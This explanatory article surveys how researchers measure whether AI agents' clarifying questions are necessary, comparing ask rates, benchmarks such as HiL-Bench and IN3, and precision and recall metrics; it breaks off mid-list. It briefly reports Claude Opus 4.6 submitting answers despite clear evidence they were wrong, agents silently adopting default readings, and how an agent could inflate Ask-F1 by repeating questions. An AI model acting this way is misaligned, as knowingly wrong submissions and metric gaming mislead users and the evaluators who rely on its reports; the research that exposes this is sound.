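# Measuring whether clarifying questions from AI agents are necessary and useful

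## What makes a clarifying question good or bad?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search, files or code. OpenAI's glossary for its coding agent Codex describes an agent as a worker that reasons over context, uses tools and completes a task. Software around the model, called the harness, controls what text the model receives and runs the tools it calls for. An agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the harness. For this reason, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a fixed set of test tasks, or benchmark, with incomplete instructions, runs every model in every harness.

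Users often give incomplete instructions because they are in a hurry or do not know which details matter. An agent that meets a gap can stop and ask the user a clarifying question, which is a question meant to learn something about the task. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write up an answer, sorts their behaviour into asking, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed the gap. An agent may also search for the missing fact or work on the parts of the task that do not depend on it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes both of these options in a mathematical model of the agent's choices.

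Roughly, a good question is one whose answer is worth more than the trouble of getting it. The idea goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* advised designers to let a program ask about a user's intentions while considering "the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly". Horvitz's test program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then waited, asked, or opened the calendar without asking, depending on that probability and on the expected benefits and drawbacks of each action. LookOut had essentially one thing to ask about, but today's agents write their own questions about whatever seems unclear, so they can ask the wrong question as well as ask at the wrong time.

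### How an agent asks, and what asking costs

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model asks questions by calling a tool named AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation, each call holds one to four questions with two to four suggested answers each, and work pauses until the user replies. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) recounts that the company's engineers found answering questions in plain text took longer than it should, and that they tried two other designs before settling on the tool. By contrast, Daniel Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes test versions of Codex in which a question waits in a corner of the screen while the agent keeps working, and the user can answer it later or skip it.

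Agents also ask for permission, for example before they delete files. Unlike a clarifying question, which is about what the user wants, a permission request is about whether the agent may take a step it has already chosen. Studies differ in which requests they count. Huang and colleagues count any explicit request to the user for information or permission. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, count clarifications, confirmations and requests to respond to a suggestion, but leave out exchanges that the task's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity. Two studies can therefore report different ask rates (the share of tasks on which an agent asks at least one clarifying question) for the same behaviour.

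*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, lists three drawbacks of asking. The user has to interrupt other work, the task stops until the reply arrives, and a user who gets too many questions loses confidence in the agent. Wang and colleagues count the drawbacks differently because in their model one person supervises several agents at once. They penalize every period in which a task remains unfinished (more for urgent tasks), every search the agent makes, every notification to the user, and the time the user spends answering. Notifying and answering have separate penalties because an agent may find the answer before the user gets to the question and withdraw it, so that the user loses only the moment it took to notice it. In their opening example, two coding agents are waiting for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs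 to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. One task has to wait while the person deals with the other agent's question.

The burden of answering questions is easy to underestimate because it may not slow people down. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment in which 48 people, most of them German university students, answered emails in the role of a human resources manager. In some rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them with a question about every two minutes, by telephone or instant message. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, participants finished the emails in a little over 20 minutes when interrupted and nearly 23 minutes when not. They made no more mistakes when interrupted, though they wrote somewhat shorter messages. But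 they rated their stress at more than 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with about 7 in the uninterrupted rounds, and reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Few agents ask questions every two minutes, and the laboratory sessions were short, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, measuring only completion time would have made the interruptions look beneficial.

Users also have limited patience. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) train an assistant with simulated users who may stop answering after a number of questions the assistant doesn't know in advance. A trivial question can then use up the agent's chance to ask an important one.

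A good question can save work. *HIL-BENCH*, another benchmark of unclear tasks, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, compares the agent with an experienced engineer, who settles what can be settled alone and asks before committing to a choice that could waste hours of work. Some wrong assumptions do worse than waste work because their effects can't be undone, as when an email goes to the wrong people. Even so, an agent should ask only when that is better than making a sensible assumption. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects models that work as agents to fill in unstated details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

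### One request, four questions

Suppose a user writes, "Prepare the quarterly sales report and send it to the team." The company's fiscal year starts in February, so its first fiscal quarter is February to April, while the first calendar quarter is January to March. The agent could ask four questions.

| Question | Where the answer is | What follows from a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal or calendar quarter? | With the user | The whole report covers the wrong months |
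| Which team? | With the user | The report goes to the wrong people |
| Where are the sales data? | In the project folder | The agent has no figures until it opens the folder |
| Which colour for the charts? | Nowhere: the user accepts either | Nothing |

The word "quarterly" makes the request ambiguous, meaning the request can reasonably be read in more than one way. Either reading leads to a complete and sensible report, but only one is what the user wants. A request is underspecified when it leaves out something the task depends on. Huang and colleagues make both kinds of request from one task, which asks for an exact count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the underspecified version names the file without saying what the agent should produce.

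The line between ambiguity and missing information is not sharp. Pu and colleagues list "Send the report to the team" among their examples of missing context, and "the team" could count as a missing name. But if the user runs exactly two teams, it looks more like a phrase with two readings. Elfeki and colleagues add requests that contradict themselves, such as one that asks for statistics about schools in northern California and then names schools in the south. Huang and colleagues use "underspecification" for both ambiguous and missing information, while Pu and colleagues use it only for missing information and leave ambiguity out of their tests.

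Every request leaves out nearly everything, and what counts as a gap depends on the user's purpose. A request for charts may not mention their colour, but that isn't a gap if nothing the user cares about depends on it. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant might ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture will advertise furniture, the question about the table is more useful, even though the one about food sounds more natural.

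Researchers have five main ways to test a question, and the sales report shows why they need more than one:

- Was the request unclear? Two careful colleagues could take "quarterly" to mean different months, but neither would call the request unclear because it names no chart colour.
- Could the agent have looked it up? The sales data are in the project folder, so to ask where they are is to ask a redundant question, one whose answer is already in the request, the conversation or material the agent can inspect.
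- How much did the answer tell the agent? If the agent thought the fiscal and the calendar quarter equally likely, the reply removes all of that uncertainty, an information gain of one bit, and a reply about two equally likely colours would score exactly the same.
- Did the answer change what the agent should do? The reply about the team changes who receives the report and so has decision value (the improvement in the agent's best course of action once it has the answer), while the reply about the colour has none.
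- Was the result better? The agent may ask about the quarter, hear "fiscal", and still deliver a report that starts in January.

By these tests, the questions about the quarter and the team are necessary because the agent cannot reliably do what the user wants without the answers. Zhang and colleagues combine several of these tests in a single rating. A question rates highly if the answer is not yet in the conversation, the agent cannot retrieve it with tools, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. The last condition, that the question is answerable, is easy to forget. A sales manager can say which quarter the report should cover but may not know which database table records returned goods. The rater does not see the user's reply or the final outcome, so the rating is a forecast of how useful the answer will be.

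### How researchers set up a test

Grading a clarifying question requires knowing what the user wanted, but in everyday use people rarely write that down in full. Most studies therefore start with a complete task, hide a fact from the agent, let the agent ask for it, and check the finished work against the original instructions.

Suppose the complete version of the example names the fiscal quarter, the regional sales team, the project folder and blue charts. The researchers then need to decide what to hide. Pu and colleagues have a language model split the instructions into pieces and score each one 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales: criticality, or whether the task would fail without it, and guessability, or whether the agent could infer it from context. They rank the pieces by

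priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The name of the team would plausibly score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and the type of quarter 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, since an agent might infer it from the company's habits. The location of the data is critical but easy to find, so it scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The colour scores 0 because nothing depends on it. The researchers can delete a high-scoring piece or replace it with something vaguer, such as "the team" for "the regional sales team". Elfeki and colleagues instead have trained people plant three to five gaps in each task. Many of these gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work and looked at the files or the database.

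A simulated user is a language model that plays the user and answers the agent's questions from the hidden facts. Pu and colleagues give theirs the original instructions and the list of removed pieces. It answers questions about those pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. Elfeki and colleagues allow theirs less freedom. A model compares the agent's question with a list of registered gaps and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". A question about the chart colour would get the second reply. Simulated users make it practical to repeat a test thousands of times, but researchers need to check separately how well they stand in for people. Huang and colleagues don't use a simulated user. When an agent asks a question, it gets no reply, and the researchers replace its result with the same agent's average result on the complete instructions.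 This assumes that the user's answer would have restored everything that was missing.

One run is weak evidence, so researchers compare several. Elfeki and colleagues run each task in three ways: with information missing and no way to ask for it, with information missing and a tool for asking questions, and with all the information supplied at the start. The third, the full-information run, is the reference. If the agent gets the sales report wrong even when the instructions specify the fiscal quarter and the regional team, the report is too hard for it, and no question could have helped. If it succeeds with full information but fails when it cannot ask, the missing facts mattered.

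Checking an agent's work is simplest when a program can do it. Huang and colleagues wrote programs that inspect the files an agent produced and the log of its actions, and score whether it completed the task separately from whether it obeyed the restrictions. For the sales report, a program could check that the totals cover the correct months and that the recipients match the regional team's addresses. When a program can't check the work, researchers use an AI judge, a language model that grades questions or transcripts. Pranav M R and colleagues' judge applies a yes-or-no check for each hidden detail, such as whether the car is red, to the description the assistant wrote after questioning the user. Zhang and colleagues' judge rates the questions themselves.

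Agents do not behave identically each time, so studies repeat every task, commonly three times. Many report pass@3, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of three attempts. Huang and colleagues illustrate how pass@3 can hide inconsistency with two agents that both succeed in a third of their attempts. One agent succeeds once in three attempts on every task, so its pass@3 is 100%. The other succeeds every time on a third of the tasks and never on the rest, so its pass@3 is 33%.

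Pass@3 rewards guessing, which is a problem when studying clarifying questions. Suppose an agent never asks whether "quarter" means fiscal or calendar quarter, and instead picks one at random in each attempt. The probability that it is right at least once in three attempts is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, and the probability that it is right all three times is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. A user who gets one report has a 50% chance of getting the right one.

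## Why is it not enough to count how often an agent asks?

A good pass rate can come from lucky guesses, so an evaluator might instead count how often the agent asks. This ask rate is easy to collect, because someone only has to mark whether each run contains a question. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues mark a run as asking even when the user never replies or the run times out. They do not count doubts that appear only in the model's private reasoning, or optional follow-ups unrelated to the task.

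The resulting percentage mixes asking where a question is necessary with asking where it is not:

ask rate = (share of tasks that need a question × rate of asking on those) + (share that need none × rate of asking on those)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 tasks need a question. Agent A asks on 80% of those and 10% of the rest, which comes to 31% of all tasks. Agent B also asks on 31% of tasks, but picks them at random.

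| | 300 tasks that need a question | 700 tasks that need none | All 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | asks on 240 (80%) | asks on 70 (10%) | asks on 310 (31%) |
| Agent B | asks on 93 (31%) | asks on 217 (31%) | asks on 310 (31%) |

Both agents have an ask rate of 31%, but agent B fails to ask a necessary question on 207 tasks and asks an unnecessary one on 217. For agent A, those counts are 60 and 70. An agent could also reach the same rate by asking on all 300 tasks that need a question and on only 10 others, or by asking on none of the 300 and on 310 others.

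The ask rate also depends on the share of tasks that need a question, even when the agent stays the same. If 10% of tasks need one, agent A's ask rate is 17% (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%). If 60% do, it is 52%, a rise of seven points for every ten-point increase in that share. Agent B's rate is 31% in both cases, so it asks more often than agent A on the first set of tasks and less often on the second. This makes it hard to compare ask rates between two benchmarks, or two months of customer data, without knowing the share for each.

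### Rates from real use

In a 2026 study of how people work with Claude Code, Anthropic measured how often it asks questions and how often people interrupt it in everyday use. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones. According to a blog post by Cosmic, a software company, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and people interrupted in 7.1%.

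Cosmic concludes that a well-designed agent can act as its own safety mechanism by pausing when it meets ambiguity. The figures are compatible with that, but also with less flattering explanations. Complex goals probably contain more gaps, so a larger share of turns needs a question, and the ask rate rises even if the agent is no better at spotting gaps. An agent that asked at random intervals would also ask more during long, complicated work. Telling these explanations apart would require judging which turns needed a question, including those in which Claude did not ask one.

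The count also covers several kinds of question. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists Claude's most common reasons for stopping in the same study: to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information (21%), and to clarify a vague request (13%). A choice between approaches may matter a great deal to the user, or it may be something the agent should have settled alone. Diagnostic information may be an error message that only the user can see, or a log file that the agent could have opened. Cosmic's figures are also shares of turns, so they are hard to compare with a benchmark's ask rate. For example, a twenty-turn session with one question has an ask rate of 5% by turn and 100% by task.

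### Separate rates for vague and clear tasks

One fix is to separately report how often an agent asks on vague tasks and on clear tasks. This requires tasks already sorted into vague and clear, and sorting them is difficult. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a set, called IN3 (Intention-in-Interaction). GPT-4 wrote the tasks, starting from human-written examples, and suggested whether each was vague and what was missing. Human annotators then revised these suggestions and rated the importance of each missing detail from 1 to 3. For example, "Locate the best yoga class in my city" leaves out the city, rated 3 because no search can start without it, and the meaning of "best", rated 2.

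*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) scores models on IN3 with two numbers. The vague ask rate is the share of vague tasks on which the model asks at least one question. The clear-task direct rate is the share of clear tasks on which it responds without asking. Agent A would score 80% on the first and 90% on the second, and agent B would score 31% and 69%. An agent that always asks would score 100% and 0%. Changing the proportion of vague tasks doesn't change either number, as long as the tasks within each group stay similar.

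An agent that often asks questions on vague tasks may ask just as often on clear ones, so its question rate on vague tasks alone doesn't show whether it recognizes ambiguity. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, some of them ambiguous, compares permissive and conservative instructions about asking questions. Under the permissive instructions, agents asked often on both ambiguous and fully specified tasks. The conservative instructions sharply reduced unnecessary questions but often suppressed necessary ones too, especially when the task's objective was unclear. In those cases, the agents usually went ahead with a default interpretation without mentioning it.

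Changing an agent's instructions mostly changes how unsure it must be before it asks. Suppose a permissive prompt raised agent A's ask rate from 80% to 95% on the 300 tasks that need a question and from 10% to 50% on the other 700. The agent would catch 45 more real gaps but ask 280 more needless questions. If it had instead become better at recognizing gaps, it would ask more often on the first group without asking much more often on the second. In AM-Bench, the ask rate also varies with the harness.

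Merging the two numbers into a single accuracy brings back the old problem. Qian and colleagues calculate vagueness judgement accuracy, the share of all tasks that a model correctly sorts into vague or clear. But the IN3 test set has 95 vague tasks and only 13 clear ones, so a model that calls everything vague would be right on 95 of 108, or 88%. None of the four models they tested reached that. Their own model, Mistral-Interact, scored 85%, GPT-4 82%, Llama 2 80% and Mistral 7B 49%. In a preliminary trial with ten tasks, Llama 2 had done worse than Mistral 7B. It judged six tasks correctly, and only 7 of its 23 questions concerned details that the annotators thought necessary, while Mistral 7B judged eight correctly and 7 of its 8 questions were necessary. Qian and colleagues describe Llama 2 as unable to recognize goals that were already clear. That weakness barely lowers a model's accuracy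 when seven in eight tasks are vague, which plausibly explains why Llama 2 scored about 30 points higher than Mistral 7B on the full test.

In much newer work, *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same test set and train a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to ask only when asking helps. At a chosen point in a task, they run the rest of the task several times for the same hidden user goal. Usually two runs let the agent carry on as it likes, and three begin with a question about one of two candidate topics. They take the difference between the two groups' average results as the value of asking at that point. A small extra model learns to predict this difference and, once trained, triggers a question only when the prediction is above zero. The trained agent had the highest average score in all ten of their test settings.

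On IN3 it asked on 85.6% of the vague tasks and had a judgement accuracy of 84%. Huang and colleagues also plotted the two measures against each other for several methods, and found that methods with similar ask rates on vague tasks could differ substantially in accuracy. The make-up of the test set shows where such a difference comes from:

accuracy = (95 × vague ask rate + 13 × clear-task direct rate) ÷ 108

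If two methods have the same vague ask rate, their accuracy can differ only through the 13 clear tasks, and so by at most 12 points. By the same formula, CLEAT's two figures imply that the agent went ahead without asking on about 72% of the clear tasks, compared with 0% for an agent that always asks. But the agent that always asks would have the higher accuracy, 88% to CLEAT's 84%. The simple average of the vague ask rate and the clear-task direct rate gives a more sensible order, with 79% for CLEAT and 50% for always asking. However, with only 13 clear tasks, each one moves the clear-task direct rate by nearly eight points in a single run.

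Separate rates still count a run as asking no matter what the question was about. One of CLEAT's test cases, from the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has the user choose between "awful huge iron walking sock" and "huge awful iron walking sock". The request wrongly states that adjectives go in order of word length. Agents from three training methods all sought clarification, so they would all have the same ask rate on this case. The CLEAT agent asked about the ordering rule and then chose the first phrase, which is correct. The other two did not challenge the false rule and chose the second.

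### Precision and recall in HiL-Bench

To score what a question is about, a researcher needs a list of things worth asking about. Scale AI's benchmark, HiL-Bench, has such a list because people planted several gaps in each task. Its 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries, contain 1,131 planted gaps. About 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous wording and 22% are contradictions.

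Elfeki and colleagues try to ensure that these gaps are real obstacles. Each gap must have one exact answer that the agent cannot look up, guess, or infer from the answer to another gap. Reviewers reject gaps that a common default would fill, such as three retries after a failure, because the agent could guess them. The researchers also test each task on reference models, which must solve it no more than 5% of the time when they cannot ask questions. When given every answer, at least one model must solve it close to 90% of the time.

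To check that agents find many of the gaps only during the work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with the question tool but no access to the database or its documentation. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had that access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often in the text of the request. A test that covers only the questions an agent asks at the outset would therefore miss most of the gaps this agent could find.

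The benchmark scores questions with two measures from the study of search engines, and combines them:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all planted gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A question is relevant if the simulated user matches it to a planted gap. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. Elfeki and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of those gaps. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 4 ÷ 50 = 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that asks a single good question has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that asks 50.

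The table gives the results for four models that were current in spring 2026. The database tasks average 3.99 gaps each, and the software tasks average 3.55.

| Tasks | Model | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | pass@3 with full information | pass@3 when able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
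| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 1.8 | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

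The two GPT models rarely ask questions. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one per database task, so it could not have resolved more than about a quarter of the gaps even if every question had addressed one. Its questions were fairly good, since more than half were relevant. Elfeki and colleagues attribute the low number of questions to the models not noticing the gaps. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind.

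Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on database tasks. It asked 6.6 questions per task, and more than four of them did not address a gap. It resolved slightly fewer gaps than Claude Opus 4.6, which asked about two fewer questions per task. On software tasks, Gemini asked far fewer questions, and its precision was higher.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the best example of why counting questions is not enough. It asked about as many questions per database task (4.5) as per software task (4.7), but its software questions were half as likely to address missing information, and its Ask-F1 was 29.9% on software tasks compared with 57.5% on database tasks. It also did not always ask when it noticed a problem. Elfeki and colleagues examined 20 database runs in which it had a question tool and failed by pursuing the wrong goal or making something up. In eight of them, it had clear evidence that its answer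 was wrong but submitted it anyway.

### Does a better Ask-F1 mean better work?

Elfeki and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task it received up to one more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found. They trained on 120 tasks of each kind and tested on 30 others. On database tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and pass@3 from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and pass@3 from 1% to 7%. A model trained on only one kind of task also improved on the other, but by less.

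This is encouraging, but the link between the two measures is partly built into the benchmark. An agent can pass a task only by resolving all its gaps, so training that raises recall should also raise the pass rate. The result does not show that precision matters for the finished work, and precision was not the main thing the reward encouraged. A hit earns 0.3 points and a miss loses 0.1, so asking a question raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap, even before the bonus at the end. The 13-point gain is also only about four of the 30 test tasks.

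Across models, Ask-F1 and the pass rate agree less well. They put the four models in the same order on database tasks, but on software tasks Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest pass rate. In a longer list of results from the same paper, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 have almost equal Ask-F1 scores on database tasks, at 31% and 32%, but GLM-5.1 passes 33% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 only 17%. GLM-5.1 has a precision of 21% and a recall of 55%, while GPT-5.4 has 54% and 23%. An agent that asks many unnecessary questions and one that rarely asks can therefore have the same Ask-F1, much as agents A and B had the same ask rate of 31%. Reporting precision and recall side by side avoids this, since recall tracks whether the agent can finish the task and precision tracks how much of the user's attention it wastes.

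### What the list of gaps leaves out

Precision can be too low if the list is incomplete. Suppose a researcher removes the quarter and the team from the sales report request, and the agent asks whether to include March figures that the accountants have not yet approved. A manager might find that question useful, but it matches nothing on the list, so the simulated user replies that it is irrelevant and precision falls. Some of the misses in the table may be questions like this. To find out how many, someone would have to read the rejected questions and judge whether each was useful.

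The matching rules also favour narrow questions asked one at a time. The simulated user rejects questions that are on the right topic but too broad. When one question covers two gaps, the simulated user answers only the gap that the question targets most directly. An agent that asked "Which quarter do you mean, and which team should get it?" would therefore have to ask again about the quarter or the team. Many people would rather answer both at once, as Claude Code's question tool allows. An agent that groups its questions sensibly could score lower on recall without being any worse for its user.

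Every task in HiL-Bench needs several questions, so the benchmark cannot detect needless questions on clear tasks. An agent with an excellent Ask-F1 might still question users whose requests were clear. On the fully specified tasks in Ambig-DS, the needless questions were mostly about style preferences, facts already in the request or the data, or modelling guidance outside the scope of the task. Adding clear tasks to HiL-Bench and applying the same formula would not work, because a clear task has no gaps and recall would be zero divided by zero. To catch this behaviour, a test of precision and recall needs a companion set of clear tasks and a direct rate of needless questions on them, like the one on IN3.

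An agent can also raise its score by repeating questions. A question counts as relevant if it matches a planted gap, and the printed definition doesn't exclude gaps that the user has already cleared up. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with ten questions has a precision of 40% and an Ask-F1 of 53%. If it then asked ten more questions, all repeats of ones it knew to be relevant, its precision would rise to 14 ÷ 20 = 70% and its Ask-F1 to 75%, although it would have learned nothing new and asked the user twice as many questions.

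The published figures suggest that this did not happen much. Multiplying the questions per task by precision gives the number of relevant questions. If each of those resolved a new gap, dividing their number by the gaps per task should give recall. For Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks, this is 4.5 × 54.3% ÷ 3.99 = 61.2%, which matches the reported recall. The other seven rows of the table also agree to within about half a point. Repeated questions were therefore either rare or left out of the count, but an agent trained directly on the printed formula could learn to raise its score by repeating questions. The reward in the training experiment deducts points for repeats to prevent this.

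Finally, each gap has the same weight. A question about who receives a confidential report counts as much as a question about how to round the totals, as long as both details are on the list and the task fails without them. CLEAT instead uses IN3's importance levels to calculate the share of missing details that an agent recovers, giving more weight to the more important ones. Its agent asked questions on 86% of the vague tasks and recovered 68% of the missing details by this measure, so asking something was easier than asking about everything that mattered.

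### When the rate alone is enough

An ask rate can still be informative if it is extreme and the researcher knows roughly how many tasks need a question. The sum at the start of this section then limits how often the agent can be asking on each kind of task. The rate of asking on tasks that need a question can't be higher than the overall rate divided by the share of such tasks. If 30% of tasks need a question and an agent asks on 3% of all tasks, it asks on at most a tenth of the tasks where it should. If it asks on 80% of all tasks, it asks on at least 50 of every 70 tasks that need no question.

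A low asking rate is most informative when every task needs a question. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tests models on two groups of deliberately vague requests, one vaguer than the other. To check that the requests were too vague, two annotators compared 50 from each group with the complete versions and decided whether they would ask before answering. Each would have asked about at least 96% of the less vague requests and all of the vaguer ones. Without a prompt encouraging questions, the model Qwen3.5-27B asked about 1.6% of the first group and 2.0% of the second. Mislabeled tasks could not plausibly explain rates this low. The model guessed, but the rates don't show whether it failed to notice the missing information or noticed and answered anyway.

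*EgoUseBench* (2026) finds something similar in newer agents that operate websites using what the user sees through a first-person camera. On 28 tasks that called for clarification, the model Terra ended with the right item 23 times, a pass rate of 82%. The researchers also reviewed what Terra knew when it made each choice, which the pass rate doesn't measure. It had received an answer that settled the matter only once, and in 20 cases at least two items were still plausible.

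Interpreting these figures depends heavily on knowing whether a question was necessary. Terra was right on 23 of the 28 tasks, but it should have been right on about 14 if it had been choosing between two equally likely items each time. It may have been lucky, but it seems more likely that some requests leaned towards one item, or that the agent picked up on cues that the reviewers did not count as decisive. In those cases, going ahead without a question may have been reasonable.

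## Was the request really ambiguous?

Before any agent starts work, researchers can check whether a request like those given to Terra is ambiguous. They can have people or models label each request as clear or unclear, or they can estimate how many things the user could plausibly have meant and how likely each is.

### Labelling requests as clear or unclear

Many labelled datasets are derived from AmbigQA, a 2020 collection of questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators decided whether each question was ambiguous and, if so, rewrote it once for each reading and added the answers. For "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?", they wrote one version about the recording (Merry Clayton) and one about the tour (Lisa Fischer).

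The annotators did not always agree. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) took about 2,000 of the questions and discarded 170 with conflicting annotations. Annotators had marked 58.5% of the remaining 1,832 as ambiguous. Discarding the disputed questions gives cleaner labels but probably also removes many borderline cases, which are the hardest for an agent to judge.

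Labels can also be wrong when nobody disputes them. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) checked AmbigQA questions by hand and found some that had only one answer as worded. For "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?", annotators had added a reading about the first woman to do so, which is a different question. They had also split "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" into two readings, although it is a single request with two parts. The check confirmed that "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" is ambiguous, because botanists and cooks give different answers.

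Baan and colleagues point out that several popular alternatives to AmbigQA draw on it or its source questions and inherit their problems. One of these is CLAMBER (2024), a benchmark of whether models recognize ambiguous requests and ask good questions about them. Good results on both AmbigQA and CLAMBER are therefore weaker evidence than good results on two independent benchmarks.

Some researchers now use models instead of people to label requests. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) train a small open model to either answer a request or ask about it, using about 10,000 examples labelled this way. Five language models answer each request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If any answer differs from the others, the request counts as unclear. An AI judge also decides whether the request lacks something essential. When the two results conflict, another model decides.

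The verdicts conflicted on 52% of the training requests, about as often as two coin tosses would, and on 28% to 47% of requests in three test sets. One reason is that the verdicts measure different things. Five models will write five different poems about autumn even though the request is clear. All five might also assume that "quarterly" means calendar quarters, and so agree, when the user means fiscal quarters.

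Yang and colleagues score the trained model, also called CLAIM, on accuracy and F1. F1 is calculated like Ask-F1, but counts requests flagged as unclear instead of questions asked. The table also gives the scores a model would get by calling every request unclear.

| Test set | Share labelled unclear | CLAIM: accuracy | CLAIM: F1 | Calling everything unclear: accuracy | Calling everything unclear: F1 |
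|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test (machine-generated requests) | 61.9% | 81.9% | 85.0% | 61.9% | 76.5% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 87.0% | 92.6% | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

On IN3, flagging every request as unclear beats the trained model, CLAIM, on both accuracy and F1. CLAIM's scores imply that it flagged 87 of the 95 unclear requests and 6 of the 13 clear ones. On CLAMBER, CLAIM's F1 is barely higher than flagging every request would give. Its accuracy is more informative, and the two scores together imply that it flagged about 74% of the unclear requests and 44% of the clear ones.

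Models trained on one set's labels also transfer poorly to another set. When Yang and colleagues trained the same base model on IN3's labels, it reached 90% accuracy on IN3 but only 56% on CLAMBER, where guessing gets 50%. Its CLAMBER scores imply that it flagged 57% of the unclear requests and 45% of the clear ones, so it was not simply calling everything unclear. It probably did poorly because the two sets define "unclear" differently. IN3 is about details missing from tasks, while CLAMBER covers questions on general topics.

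A model that is good at labeling requests as ambiguous or clear may still not ask a clarifying question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) compares how models judge questions with how they respond when asked those questions directly. The models could often tell that a question was ambiguous, but they rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer it.

The most basic problem with a yes-or-no label is that it ignores how likely each reading is. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but usually doesn't. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which most likely refers to the US bill, although Canada and Australia have ten-dollar bills too. An annotator who knows this could defend either label, but asking which country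 the user meant would usually waste the user's time.

### Measuring the spread of readings

Zhang and Choi replace the label with a score for how much a question is likely to help. They divide the work into three steps: deciding whether to ask, writing the question, and responding using the user's answer. Suppose a user asks "Who won the US Open?" Without asking a question, the model answers Novak Djokovic. If it asks which event, the user says women's singles, and the model can correctly answer Coco Gauff.

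The experiments test only the decision whether to ask, so they hold the quality of the question constant. GPT-3.5 sees all the readings of a request and writes a question that distinguishes them, along with the reply that fits each one. The results therefore show how much a good decision helps when the question is also good. An agent that writes its own questions would probably gain less.

Their method for making the decision, IntentSim, works as follows:

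1. The model reads the request and writes the clarifying question it would ask.
2. The same model plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model checks each pair of replies and groups them if one implies the other.
4. The share of replies in each group is taken as the probability of that reading.
5. The score is the entropy of these shares, which is zero if all replies fall into one group and rises as they spread more evenly over more groups.

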